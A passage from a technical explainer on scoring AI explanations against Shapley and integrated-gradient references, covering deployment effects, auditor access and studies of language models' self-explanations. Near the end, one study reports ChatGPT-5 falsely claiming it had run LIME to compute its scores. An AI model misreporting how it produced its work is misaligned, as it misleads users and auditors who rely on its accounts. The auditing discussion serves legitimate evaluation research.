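One difference is quantisation, which stores a model's weights at reduced precision to save memory and time. Suppose a service rounds the weights in the running model to the nearest quarter. The weight of 0.4 becomes 0.5, so the Shapley value of x3 rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and ties with x1 and x2. Loading the same quantised version solves this for Shapley values. It also solves it for integrated gradients if the system rounds only its weights, because the output still changes smoothly with the input. If the system also rounds the numbers that pass between layers, the output changes in small steps and its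 slope is zero almost everywhere. Software often avoids this by skipping the rounding when it computes gradients, but the results are then the gradients of a slightly different function.

Expert routing causes a different problem. Some large models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A tiny change in the input can switch a token to another expert and make the output jump, but gradients don't capture the jump. For example, if a function outputs x when x is below 0.5 and x + 1 otherwise, its output rises by 2 as x goes from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 on both sides of the jump, so integrated gradients gives x a score of only 1. With several features, the completeness check reveals the gap but not which feature caused it. Shapley values include the jump because they depend only on outputs. In some designs, each expert accepts a limited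 number of tokens at a time, so other customers' requests can affect the route, and a private copy of the weights won't reproduce that effect.

Many products also search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt. An evaluator can keep those documents fixed and compute integrated gradients for the combined text, but this leaves out the user's influence on which documents were retrieved. Shapley sampling can include that influence by running a new search for each coalition, or exclude it by reusing the original documents.

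The same choice arises with tools such as calculators and web browsers. Tools that act on the world need a simulated version, because an evaluator who sends thousands of altered requests to an agent with email access may cause it to send real messages.

Filters can alter the output after the model has produced it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns, in its guidance on GPT-5.6, that classifiers for cyber and biology misuse run while the model writes. They can block an answer or pause it for several seconds, and they sometimes intervene in legitimate work. A shortened prompt might set off a filter that the full prompt did not. The refusal gets a low payoff, so the missing words get credit for an answer that the model might have given without them. That credit is correct in an explanation of the whole product but not in one of the model alone, so the evaluator should record refusals separately.

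### Answers reached through written reasoning

Many language models write out long reasoning before they answer, which limits gradient methods even for someone with full access. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and these probabilities change smoothly with the embeddings of the text so far. The system then picks one token. A small change in the probabilities either leaves the pick unchanged or switches it to another token, so the pick has no useful gradient.

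A backward pass from the answer treats all the reasoning before it as given. It can explain one token, or a fixed string of tokens if the evaluator adds up their log-probabilities, but it can't show how the prompt led to the reasoning.

Suppose a language model computes the running model's formula in two written steps, first h = x1·x2² and then the answer, h + 0.4·x3. Once h is in the text, the second step needs only h and x3. The direct scores for the answer are 1 for h, 0.4 for x3, and 0 for x1 and x2, even though h was computed from them.

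Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, criticise the usual way of explaining generated text for this reason. It scores each part of the answer separately, discards any credit that goes to earlier generated text, and adds up what is left for the prompt. In the example, x3 would be the only feature with any credit. Their alternative, CAGE, links the steps together:

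1. Score each generated step against all the text before it, including the earlier steps.
2. Set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that they add up to 1 for each step.
3. Pass the credit that each generated step receives back to the text it drew on, until all the credit reaches the prompt.

If a matrix A holds the scaled scores, with one row for each piece of text, the total influence along all routes is

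Y = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. In the example, the answer draws 0.714 of its credit from h and 0.286 from x3. If Shapley values score the first step, h passes half its credit to x1 and half to x2, which gives 0.357, 0.357 and 0.286. Multiplying by the output of 1.4 gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the Shapley values of the whole model. Using integrated gradients at each step gives 0.333, 0.667 and 0.4, which also matches the earlier result. The match is exact because the second step is a plain sum, and it generally fails when a later step is more complex.

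If the second step were h − 0.4·x3, then x3 would lower the answer by 0.4, but CAGE would assign it no influence because it discards negative scores. Walker and Ewetz accept this because negative scores can cancel out or make the totals unstable when they pass through many steps. They describe the graph as an abstraction that traces influence, not as an account of the model's internal computation.

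The tests of CAGE used two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and scored whole sentences instead of tokens. One test added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems and measured how many of the original sentences received roughly an equal share of the credit. CAGE beat the usual approach in 17 of 20 combinations of model and scoring method. The average over the four models rose from 0.23 to 0.43 when the scores came from removing sentences, but only from 0.42 to 0.45 with integrated gradients. Spreading credit evenly raises this measure, so a method that blurs credit over several sentences could improve without tracing the reasoning any better.

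In a second test, Walker and Ewetz deleted the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and recorded how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 80 main comparisons, with average improvements of 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on two other datasets. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185. But CAGE and the usual approach started from the same scoring methods, so the consistent advantage is good evidence that earlier steps carry information the usual approach loses.

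With black-box access, it is simpler to include the reasoning by having the model write it again for every coalition. In the example, h then changes with x1 and x2, so both receive credit. This takes many long generations, but it works even if the reasoning is hidden. CAGE needs the text of the reasoning, which Anthropic's compatibility layer does not return for Claude. Anthropic's own interface can return a summary, but Claude did not produce its answer from that summary.

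### Using an open model as a stand-in

An evaluator with no access to a hosted model's weights or probabilities might compute the reference on an open model that gives similar answers. The reference then describes the open model. Suppose the hosted model is the running model and the stand-in is

g = x1 + 0.4·x3

The hosted model and the stand-in agree at (0,0,0) and wherever x2 is 1, including (1,1,1), but the stand-in ignores x2. The stand-in's Shapley values are 1, 0 and 0.4, so its top two features are x1 and x3. An explanation that correctly names x1 and x2 as the hosted model's top two would be marked right on only one of them if it were judged by the stand-in's values.

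Similar answers to ordinary questions are weak evidence that a stand-in model is suitable. Comparing it with the original model on altered inputs is more informative. If the two models' payoffs differ by at most ε for every coalition, no feature's Shapley value can differ by more than 2ε. Similar outputs don't guarantee similar integrated gradients, because two functions can have almost equal outputs and very different slopes.

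A stand-in can also save calls without replacing the hosted model. By additivity, the hosted model's Shapley values equal the stand-in's plus the Shapley values of the difference between their payoffs. The evaluator can compute the stand-in's values without calling the hosted model, and use the hosted calls to estimate the difference. A small sample is enough if the models behave alike. Otherwise the estimate is noisier, but still not biased towards the stand-in. RegressionMSR corrects its decision trees on the same principle.

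### How much access auditors need

Outside auditors face these limits when they check a company's claims about its model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors should be able to do more than send queries. With weights and gradients, auditors can search for failures more effectively, study the model's internal workings and retrain it to test for hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also asked for auditors to have information about how companies train and deploy their models.

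Developers have serious reasons to withhold weights, which are expensive to produce, easy to copy and impossible to recall once stolen. Anyone who has the weights can also train away the model's safeguards, and each additional holder gives thieves another target. Even token probabilities reveal something about the weights. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used them, through a hosted service, to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than 20 dollars. Gradients can reveal more, because in the running model a single gradient with respect to x3 equals its exact weight, 0.4.

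Casper and colleagues proposed a compromise in which auditors run their own code on a model without being able to copy its weights. This would suit integrated gradients, which needs to return only one score per token. The auditor still has to trust that the company has provided the system it deploys. If the public service returns probabilities and the baseline input is ordinary text, the auditor can check the total of the scores against those probabilities. This check is impossible with a baseline of zero vectors, which can't be sent through a text interface.

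Auditors who want only a Shapley reference need much less access. The developer has to keep one version of the model fixed, provide the probability of a specified answer to a specified prompt, and allow enough queries. It would not have to share the weights, although it might still want to limit the queries, which number in the thousands. This access could be more useful than a copy of the weights for judging explanations of a deployed product, because the queries can pass through the same searches, tools and filters as customers' requests.

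## Scoring an explanation against the reference

With a reference attribution in hand, the evaluator can score an explanation in five steps:

1. Check that both cover the same features and the same output.
2. Express the explanation as a set of features, a ranking, a list of signs or a list of scores, whichever it supports.
3. Reduce the reference to the same form.
4. Choose a similarity measure that tests what the explanation claims, compute it for each input and average the results.
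5. Compare the average with what guessing would score and with the highest score that the reference's own errors allow.

The averaging in step 4 should come last, after computing a correlation for each input, as it does in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), which compares methods for tracing outputs to training examples. A single correlation over the pooled scores of all inputs would depend partly on whether the explanation has large scores on the same inputs as the reference, so it could be high even if the explanation ranked the features within each input badly.

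### Putting the explanation in the same form

A heat map is already a list of scores, but the units it scores may need changing. Many models split a column such as occupation into a separate yes-or-no column for each job, while an explanation treats occupation as one feature. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats this conversion as part of the model, so that each original column gets one score. The signs of the scores also need a common meaning. *XALIGN* (2026) points out that a positive score has one clear direction in a yes-or-no credit model, but in a model with three classes it is meaningful only relative to a particular class.

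Written explanations need more work. Suppose a lender's model uses income, debt, age and years at the current address, and the explanation reads: "The loan was refused because the debt is high for someone on this income. Age played no part." The evaluator would map this to the set {debt, income}. A program that searched for feature names would wrongly add age, which the explanation mentions only to rule it out. (The evaluator can test that denial separately, by checking that the reference gives age a score near zero.)

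The mapping loses the claim that debt matters relative to income, because a set can't express an interaction. It also gives no ranking, since people don't always mention the most important reason first and the order therefore can't be used as one. Some reasons, such as "the applicant seems risky", match no feature, and the evaluator should report how many of these they dropped. Paraphrases require judgement. For example, if an explanation of a film review's rating says that the reviewer hated the ending, someone has to decide whether this refers to the words "dreadful finale". Two people should do the mapping independently and report how often they agree, because mapping errors can lower the score of a faithful explanation.

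### Choosing a measure that fits the claim

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists when they would say two explanations disagree. Twenty-one mentioned different top features, 19 different signs, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different order among particular features they cared about. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

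**Top-k overlap** tests the claim that certain features mattered most. It is the number of features that appear in both the explanation's top k and the reference's top k, divided by k. Krishna and colleagues rank features by the size of their scores and ignore the signs, so a feature that strongly lowered the output can rank near the top. If an explanation lists only features that supported the answer, the evaluator should compare it with the features that have the highest positive scores in the reference.

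**Rank correlation** tests a claim about the order of all the features. Spearman's version uses d, the difference between a feature's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Tied features each get the average of the ranks they share, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Kendall's version takes the number of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Both versions run from −1 to 1. They give the bottom of the list as much weight as the top, which is a problem for long texts, where most words have scores near zero and their order is largely noise. Rank-biased overlap avoids this by measuring the overlap at every depth of the two lists and giving the first few places more weight.

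**Sign agreement** tests whether the explanation correctly identifies which features raised the output and which lowered it. The simplest version is the share of features whose signs match. Krishna and colleagues count only features in the top k of both the explanation and the reference, so a low score on their version can mean wrong signs or wrong features.

**Divergence** tests a claim about how much of the credit each feature deserves. The evaluator drops the signs and divides each list by its total, which gives two lists of shares, p and q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each with their average, m:

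JS = ½·Σ pᵢ·log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½·Σ qᵢ·log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

It is 0 for identical shares and 1 when no feature has a share in both lists.

The table applies these measures to the two references for the running model, which are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 for Shapley values and 0.333, 0.667 and 0.4 for integrated gradients:

| Measure | Claim it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 overlap | These two features mattered most | 0.5 |
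| Spearman correlation | The features mattered in this order | 0 |
| Kendall correlation | This feature mattered more than that one | 0 |
| Sign agreement, all features | This feature raised the output | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | This feature deserves this share of the credit | 0.015 |

The same two lists have identical signs, nearly identical shares of credit, and unrelated rankings. An evaluator who chose the measure after seeing the results could therefore report almost any level of agreement.

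Pearson correlation, another common choice, measures how closely two lists of scores rise and fall together. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples where it contradicts Spearman correlation. In the first, two lists have a Pearson correlation of 1 but very different rankings, which can happen when several scores are almost equal. In the second, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is −0.83, because the paper ranks features by the size of their scores and ignores the signs.

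### What guessing would score

An explanation of the running model that names two of the three features can get these overlaps:

| Features named | Against Shapley values | Against integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| x2 and x3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| x1 and x3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the three guesses | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An overlap of 0.5 sounds like partial success, but it is worse than the average guess. It is also the lowest possible score, since any two pairs chosen from three features share at least one. In general, a random guess has an expected overlap of k/n, because each feature it names has a k/n chance of being in the reference's top k. Rescaling the score makes results comparable across inputs with different numbers of features:

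adjusted overlap = (overlap − k/n) / (1 − k/n)

This is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the average guess. An overlap of 0.5 in the running model becomes −0.5.

Random rankings have an expected Spearman or Kendall correlation of 0. The rate at which signs match by chance depends on how common each sign is. If 90% of the scores in each list are positive, the signs match 82% of the time by chance.

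An explanation can score above these levels without reflecting the model at all, for example by always naming the adjectives in a review. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when an open language model's attributions can stand in for a hosted model's, uses a stricter comparison that shuffles the attributions among pieces of text with the same role and position in the prompt, so that only agreement about the content of each piece counts.

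The choice of k affects both the chance level and the claim being tested. Setting k to the number of features that the explanation names tests whether those features were the most important, but it doesn't penalise the explanation for omitting other important features. To test for omissions, the evaluator can take k from the reference. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) uses the smallest set of words that covers a given percentage of the total credit. In the running model, two features cover 70% of the credit under either reference, but covering 80% takes all three. An explanation that names only x1 and x2 would therefore be incomplete at the 80% threshold.

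### The ceiling

Errors in the reference also limit the score. When permutation sampling uses only four random orders on the running model, its top two features are wrong 10 times in 16, so an explanation that correctly names x1 and x2 would have an average overlap of 0.69 with this reference. Random guessing would average 0.67, so the comparison could hardly distinguish a perfect explanation from a random one.

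For correlations, the ceiling follows from how well two runs of the reference agree. If their correlation is r, the highest correlation that an error-free explanation can be expected to have with a single run is √r. When the explanation also varies from run to run, the ceiling is

√(r of the reference × r of the explanation)

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this formula to compare models with people's ratings of images. If two runs of the reference have a correlation of 0.81, the ceiling is 0.9 for an error-free explanation, 0.81 for one as noisy as the reference, and 0.72 for one whose own runs have a correlation of 0.64. The formula assumes independent errors, so an explanation can exceed the ceiling if, for instance, it uses the same small sample of background rows as the reference.

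Rerunning KernelSHAP can change its explanations a great deal. Hwang and colleagues ran it five times on the same predictions of a credit model, with a new random sample of 100 background rows each time. For one neural network, the top feature differed between runs in 42.9% of pairwise comparisons. Because the model had only ten features, KernelSHAP could evaluate every coalition, so the variation came from the choice of rows. On two smaller datasets, the same type of network kept its usual top feature in about 96% of runs.

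Close agreement between runs can also be misleading. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random rows with 100 representative points found by a clustering algorithm, which made the runs agree much more closely but changed the game whose Shapley values were being computed. They compared the top three features with those from the full training data and counted how often the difference exceeded a threshold based on randomly perturbed rankings. For a decision tree, this happened in 89% of comparisons when they used the representative points, but only 6% when they used random rows.

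With hosted models, the time between runs matters too. *Surrogate Fidelity* queried each model five times on 3,270 prompts. Correcting for the noise ceiling raised the median agreement between models from 0.451 to 0.455, so noise explained almost none of their disagreement. But Gemini's outputs, which were identical in all five runs, correlated at only 0.925 with its results from an earlier date, because the service had changed in between.

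Changing the baseline input or the method has a different effect from random error. An explanation can't perfectly match two references that disagree. If their top-k lists have an overlap of o, the highest possible average score against both is (1 + o)/2. For Shapley values and integrated gradients in the running model, this maximum is 0.75. The same formula applies to references from two baseline inputs. For text, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers zeros, mask tokens and padding tokens as baselines, and the overlaps between the three resulting references would show how much the choice matters. Reporting the score against each reference is better than reporting only the average, because an average of 0.75 could come from matching one reference fully or both in part. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature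 Attribution*, argue that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

### How far standard methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues measured how much six explanation methods agreed on tables, text and images. The methods were KernelSHAP, LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input), plain gradients, input × gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

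On a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. The methods agreed more on which features were in the top five, but choosing five of the seven at random gives an expected overlap of 0.71. Integrated gradients consistently agreed with input × gradient and disagreed with plain gradients. This is unsurprising, because integrated gradients multiplies a gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline and input × gradient multiplies one by the feature's value, while plain gradients aren't multiplied by either.

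Agreement was worse on news articles, where Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time, though this test is demanding, since random rankings would match about 2% of the time. Plain gradients and input × gradient shared 61% of their top words, well above the roughly 25% expected by chance.

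The results for images depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of each image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) studied how such results depend on k. They compared six methods on a small language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed best, especially for small k. Every pair that included integrated gradients or input × gradient was among those that agreed least, even though these two had agreed well with each other on Krishna and colleagues' tables. Agreement generally rose with k, as it must when k approaches the length of the sentence.

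The agreement@k measure is easy to misread. For two methods, it equals 1/(2 − overlap), so two lists with no words in common score 0.5.

Kamp and colleagues proposed choosing k, the number of top-scoring words to compare, separately for each method and sentence. They set k to the number of words that score above both their neighbours and the sentence's average. The average k was 7.3 for integrated gradients and 4.5 for SHAP, and integrated gradients agreed more with other methods. Some of that increase may come from the longer lists, which overlap more by chance. There was no gain over a fixed k above five.

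The amount of disagreement also depends on the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained neural networks to be accurate and to have plain gradients similar to their integrated gradients. On housing data, this raised the share of feature pairs that SmoothGrad and LIME put in the same order from 56% to 79% (chance is 50%), although the training used neither method. They suggest that the training made the networks closer to linear, and many attribution methods give the same result on linear models. An explanation may therefore agree closely with a reference because the model is simple, in which case most explanations would score well.

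### The XAI-Bench score

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a library for testing attribution methods on artificial data. One of its metrics, GT-Shapley, is the Pearson correlation between a method's attributions and the true Shapley values. By default, the library computes the true values by drawing missing features conditional on the known ones, which it can do because it generates the data from a known distribution.

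This default favours methods that use the same removal rule. On a neural network with correlated features, SHAP scored 0.810 and SHAPR, a variant designed to estimate conditional draws, scored 0.930. SHAP used independent draws, so part of the gap comes from the different removal rule rather than a less accurate calculation. On data that imitated measurements of wine, SHAPR again had the higher GT-Shapley score, 0.945 against 0.825. But SHAPR did worse on a test that removes the highest-scored features and retrains the model, scoring 0.549 against 0.780. The library also offers a standard based on independent draws.

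Zhuo and Ge used GT-Shapley to test IG², their version of integrated gradients with a different path and baseline. Their data had five independent features, so conditional and independent draws give the same Shapley values. But the standard still averages over the data, while some of the methods use a single baseline input:

| Method | Baseline input | GT-Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Guided IG, with an adaptive path | Zeros | 0.681 |
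| Integrated gradients | Zeros | 0.714 |
| Expected IG, with a straight path | Average over data | 0.814 |
| DeepSHAP, based on DeepLIFT | Average over data | 0.821 |
| IG² | Average over several, each built from a data example | 0.833 |
| KernelSHAP | Zeros | 0.901 |

Expected IG is ordinary integrated gradients averaged over baseline inputs from the data. This averaging accounts for 0.100 of the 0.119 by which IG² beats ordinary integrated gradients. The remaining 0.019 is smaller than the variation of 0.023 between repeated trials that Liu, Khandagale and colleagues reported for SHAP in their own test, so it is weak evidence that the new path brings the scores closer to Shapley values. Averaging can't explain all the differences in scores, because KernelSHAP did best and Zhuo and Ge list it among the methods with a zero baseline. KernelSHAP has a different advantage, since it divides credit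 by the same formula as the standard.

The running model shows both effects. The standard here is the Shapley value averaged over the eight baseline inputs made of zeros and ones:

| Attribution | x1 | x2 | x3 | Pearson correlation with the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over the eight | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
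| Shapley values, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

Averaging raises the correlation of integrated gradients from 0.33 to 0.92 without changing the path. Shapley values with a zero baseline get a perfect correlation although all three scores are wrong by this standard, because Pearson correlation is unaffected by the scale of the scores or any constant added to them. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) therefore reports the mean squared error from the true Shapley values as well as the correlation. That error is 0.024 for the last row of the table, which shows that the scores have the wrong values despite following the right pattern.

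## Studies that judged language models' explanations this way

### CC-SHAP: comparing the answer with the explanation

CC-SHAP, the measure that *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* introduced in 2023 and revised in 2024, avoids having to turn a written explanation into scores. It ignores what the explanation says and compares how much each input token contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation's text:

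1. Estimate each input token's Shapley value for the answer, using the probability of the answer as the payoff.
2. Divide each value by the sum of all the absolute values, which keeps the signs but makes the two lists comparable.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results for each input token.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists, a and b:

cos = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

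The score is 1 if the input tokens contributed to both texts in the same proportions and −1 if every contribution is reversed. The method samples 2p + 1 coalitions for an input of p tokens, so it samples 61 of about a billion possible coalitions for a 30-token question. That is roughly the number needed for one random order of the tokens and its reverse, so a single score can have a large sampling error.

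Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models, from GPT-2 to a 40-billion-parameter Falcon model, on five tasks with 100 examples each. On e-SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, average scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. The chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral mostly scored higher than the versions without chat training, and scores showed no clear trend with model size. Parcalabescu and Frank also ran earlier tests that edit the input or the reasoning and check how the output changes. The results of these tests differed widely. On e-SNLI, the share of one LLaMA 2 model's explanations judged faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test.

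Parcalabescu and Frank say that all these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A model could produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes and still appear consistent. They consider similar input contributions to the answer and the explanation necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

Similar contributions are not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful. If x1, x2 and x3 all contribute to the answer, and contribute in the same proportions to the explanation "only x3 mattered", CC-SHAP is 1 even though the explanation is false. Similar contributions are probably not necessary either. A truthful explanation that says "age played no part" has to draw on the word "age", which contributed nothing to the answer. In repeated runs on one task, the models wrote different explanations but the CC-SHAP scores hardly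 changed. Parcalabescu and Frank count this stability as an advantage, but it also suggests that the score depends little on the explanation's content.

More recent models have scored much higher. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* reports 0.74 to 0.88 on e-SNLI for six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models at full precision. The newer models may be more consistent, but different prompts or masking settings could also produce the gap. High scores are also easier to reach than they look, because cosine similarity can be high even when two explanations rank the inputs differently. For example, the Shapley values and integrated gradients of the running model have a cosine similarity of 0.96 but a rank correlation of 0.

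Storing the weights at reduced precision lowered CC-SHAP by 0.05 on average, although the score fell from 0.74 to 0.28 on e-SNLI for one 4-bit version of the largest Llama model. For a 4-bit version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, CC-SHAP and a test with planted biases moved in opposite directions. The CC-SHAP score rose from 0.82 to 0.90, while the share of explanations that passed the test fell from 90% to 42%.

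### Asking models which way a feature pushes

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) compared SHAP values with what models stated about features. They gave four small open models financial records as text and asked for the probability of bankruptcy, of loan repayment, or of a financial worker's licence expiring. For 250 cases per task, they estimated SHAP values with four permutations and a background of five representative points. This took about 1.3 million model calls in total.

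They then calculated, for each numerical feature, the correlation between its values and its SHAP values over the 250 cases. A correlation above 0.1 counted as a positive direction, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything between as neutral. In separate prompts, they named each feature and asked the model whether its impact would be positive, neutral or negative, with or without a short reason. The percentages below give the three tasks equal weight, and the counts cover all 47 features:

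| Model | Direction only | Direction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% (23 features) | 57% (27 features) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46% (21) | 47% (21) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25% (11) | 29% (14) |
| Mistral-7B | 29% (14) | 37% (16) |

Random guessing would match about 16 features, and usually between 9 and 22 if the features were independent. Only Gemma did clearly better. AlMarri and colleagues conclude that such models cannot identify a feature's impact without examples, which fits Qwen and Mistral better than it fits Gemma. Asking for a reason raised every model's average but lowered the match in 4 of the 12 model-task combinations.

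The main limitation is that the models commented on features in general, without seeing a case or a prediction, while the reference summarised how features affected 250 particular predictions. A low match shows that a model's general statements describe its typical behaviour badly. It doesn't show that the model would misreport why it refused a particular loan, because the models were not asked to explain individual decisions.

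The wording may also have caused some mismatches. In the bankruptcy task, the positive class was going bankrupt. A model that called the impact of high profits "positive" may have meant that profits are good for the company, but the comparison would count this as a claim that high profits make bankruptcy more likely. AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models based their explanations on associations with words such as "profit" rather than on how they used the numbers. They propose replacing the feature names in the prompts with neutral labels to reduce this bias.

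The reference has its own errors. Even if a feature's values and SHAP values were unrelated, a sample of 250 cases would give a correlation outside the neutral band about 11% of the time. Noise in the SHAP values, by contrast, pulls real correlations towards zero and can make a feature that matters look neutral. AlMarri and colleagues acknowledge that the attributions may depend on the background and the number of permutations, and recommend varying both.

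The same six researchers studied loan repayment in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), using three open models and the same sampling settings. They plotted SHAP values against the debt-to-income ratio and the loan's sub-grade (a detailed credit rating), then compared the plots with the direction of each feature's effect in the models' explanations. In all three models' explanations, a higher debt ratio made repayment less likely. The plots agreed for two of the models, but Gemma's SHAP values became positive at high ratios. For sub-grade, the explanations and plots agreed. The researchers report no agreement score, and because the study shares its data and methods with the three-task study, it adds little independent evidence.

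One study gives an example of how a stand-in model can mislead. LightGBM, a conventional decision-tree model trained on the same loans, treated a higher interest rate as a sign that the borrower would repay, while all three language models treated it as a sign that the borrower would not.

### Explanations given with the answer

In an early study, *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT classify film reviews as positive or negative and, in the same reply, score how important each word was to its prediction. They compared these scores with those computed by two attribution methods, LIME and occlusion (removing one word at a time). ChatGPT's scores agreed poorly with the computed scores but did about as well in tests that removed important words. Explanations that name different words can therefore do equally well on such tests, so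 poor agreement with one attribution is weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) found a clear advantage for computed explanations. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records, such as product listings from different shops, describe the same thing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B did this on ten datasets. In the same reply as each decision, the models scored the importance of each field or word and proposed a change to the records that would reverse the decision.

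The computed explanations came from three methods designed for this task, none of which uses Shapley values or integrated gradients. LEMON is a version of LIME. CERTA copies values from other records until the decision flips, and scores each field by how often changing it was necessary for the flip. MINUN searches for the smallest edit that flips the decision.

Teofili and colleagues did not use the computed scores as a standard. They put both kinds of explanation through the same test, which removed growing shares of the highest-scored features and measured the area under the curve of the model's falling accuracy:

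| | Self-explanations | Computed explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Removing whole fields, area under the curve (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Removing single words, area under the curve (lower is better) | 0.13–0.31 | Below 0.1 |
| Proposed changes to whole fields that reversed the decision | 63–81% | 82–100% |

Some of this advantage was predictable, because LEMON and CERTA build their scores by altering the records and observing the model's decisions, much as the test does. But this similarity also makes their success informative, because the test measures what happens when the model no longer has the features in question.

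A weakness of the test is that it measures accuracy against the correct labels instead of the model's original decisions. If a misleading field caused a wrong decision, removing that field may correct the decision and raise accuracy, which counts against an explanation that correctly named the field. This weakness cannot explain why, under two of the three prompts, Claude's self-explanations did far worse on its wrong decisions than on its right ones, while the computed explanations did about equally well on both.

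The self-explanations also changed with the prompt. Teofili and colleagues used a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request with worked examples. The rank correlation between field scores from different prompts was often below 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. These differences don't prove that the explanations are unfaithful, since the prompt may also change which fields the model relies on.

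Scores for whole fields often had almost no correlation with scores for the words in them. This counts less against the explanations because CERTA's correlations between the two levels were also low, averaging 0.15 to 0.35 depending on the model.

Teofili and colleagues then asked each model, in 20 conversations, how it had calculated its scores. Claude described a simple comparison of fields and said it had not run a formal algorithm. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and quoted its formulas, but sometimes called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama's accounts varied from case to case. LIME requires querying the model on many altered inputs, which cannot happen within a single reply, so ChatGPT-5's claim to have run it was false even where its scores were useful.

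### Explanations written from computed scores

Another approach is to calculate the attribution first and have a language model put it into words. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a system for credit decisions. An ensemble of four decision-tree models and a neural network predicted the risk of default. The system averaged the scores from SHAP, which used a background of 200 applicants, and LIME. Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, then received the four largest scores with their signs and wrote a short explanation. This is not a self-explanation, because Phi-2 did not make the prediction. It only had to report the scores it was given, so comparing its explanation directly with them is fair.

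Pratama and Tseng checked whether the text named only features from the list, gave their directions correctly and mentioned the most important one. They audited one case, an applicant with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow the same amount and had a predicted default risk of 94%:

| Feature | Computed score | What the text said |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | +0.118 | Raised the risk |
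| Borrowing for a business venture | −0.072 | Raised the risk |
| Income | −0.057 | Raised the risk |
| Age | −0.009 | Raised the risk |

Three of the four stated directions were wrong, and the text left out the main reason. Age was not among the four features listed in the prompt, so the model invented its claim about age rather than misreading a score. Pratama and Tseng say that one case can't show how often such errors occur. It does disprove the assumption that a model will repeat scores correctly because they are in its prompt. They recommend running the three checks on every explanation and using a fixed template if any check fails.

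They blame the errors partly on unstable attributions. Over 100 applicants, income's SHAP score had its more common sign only 53% of the time, which they compare to a coin flip. But a SHAP score compares a person's value with the background, so its sign should differ between people with high and low incomes. If x3 in the running model is 0 in half the cases and 1 in the rest, its Shapley value is −0.2 when x3 is 0 and 0.2 when x3 is 1, although raising x3 always raises the output. So the 53% is not evidence that the sign is unreliable for a given applicant.

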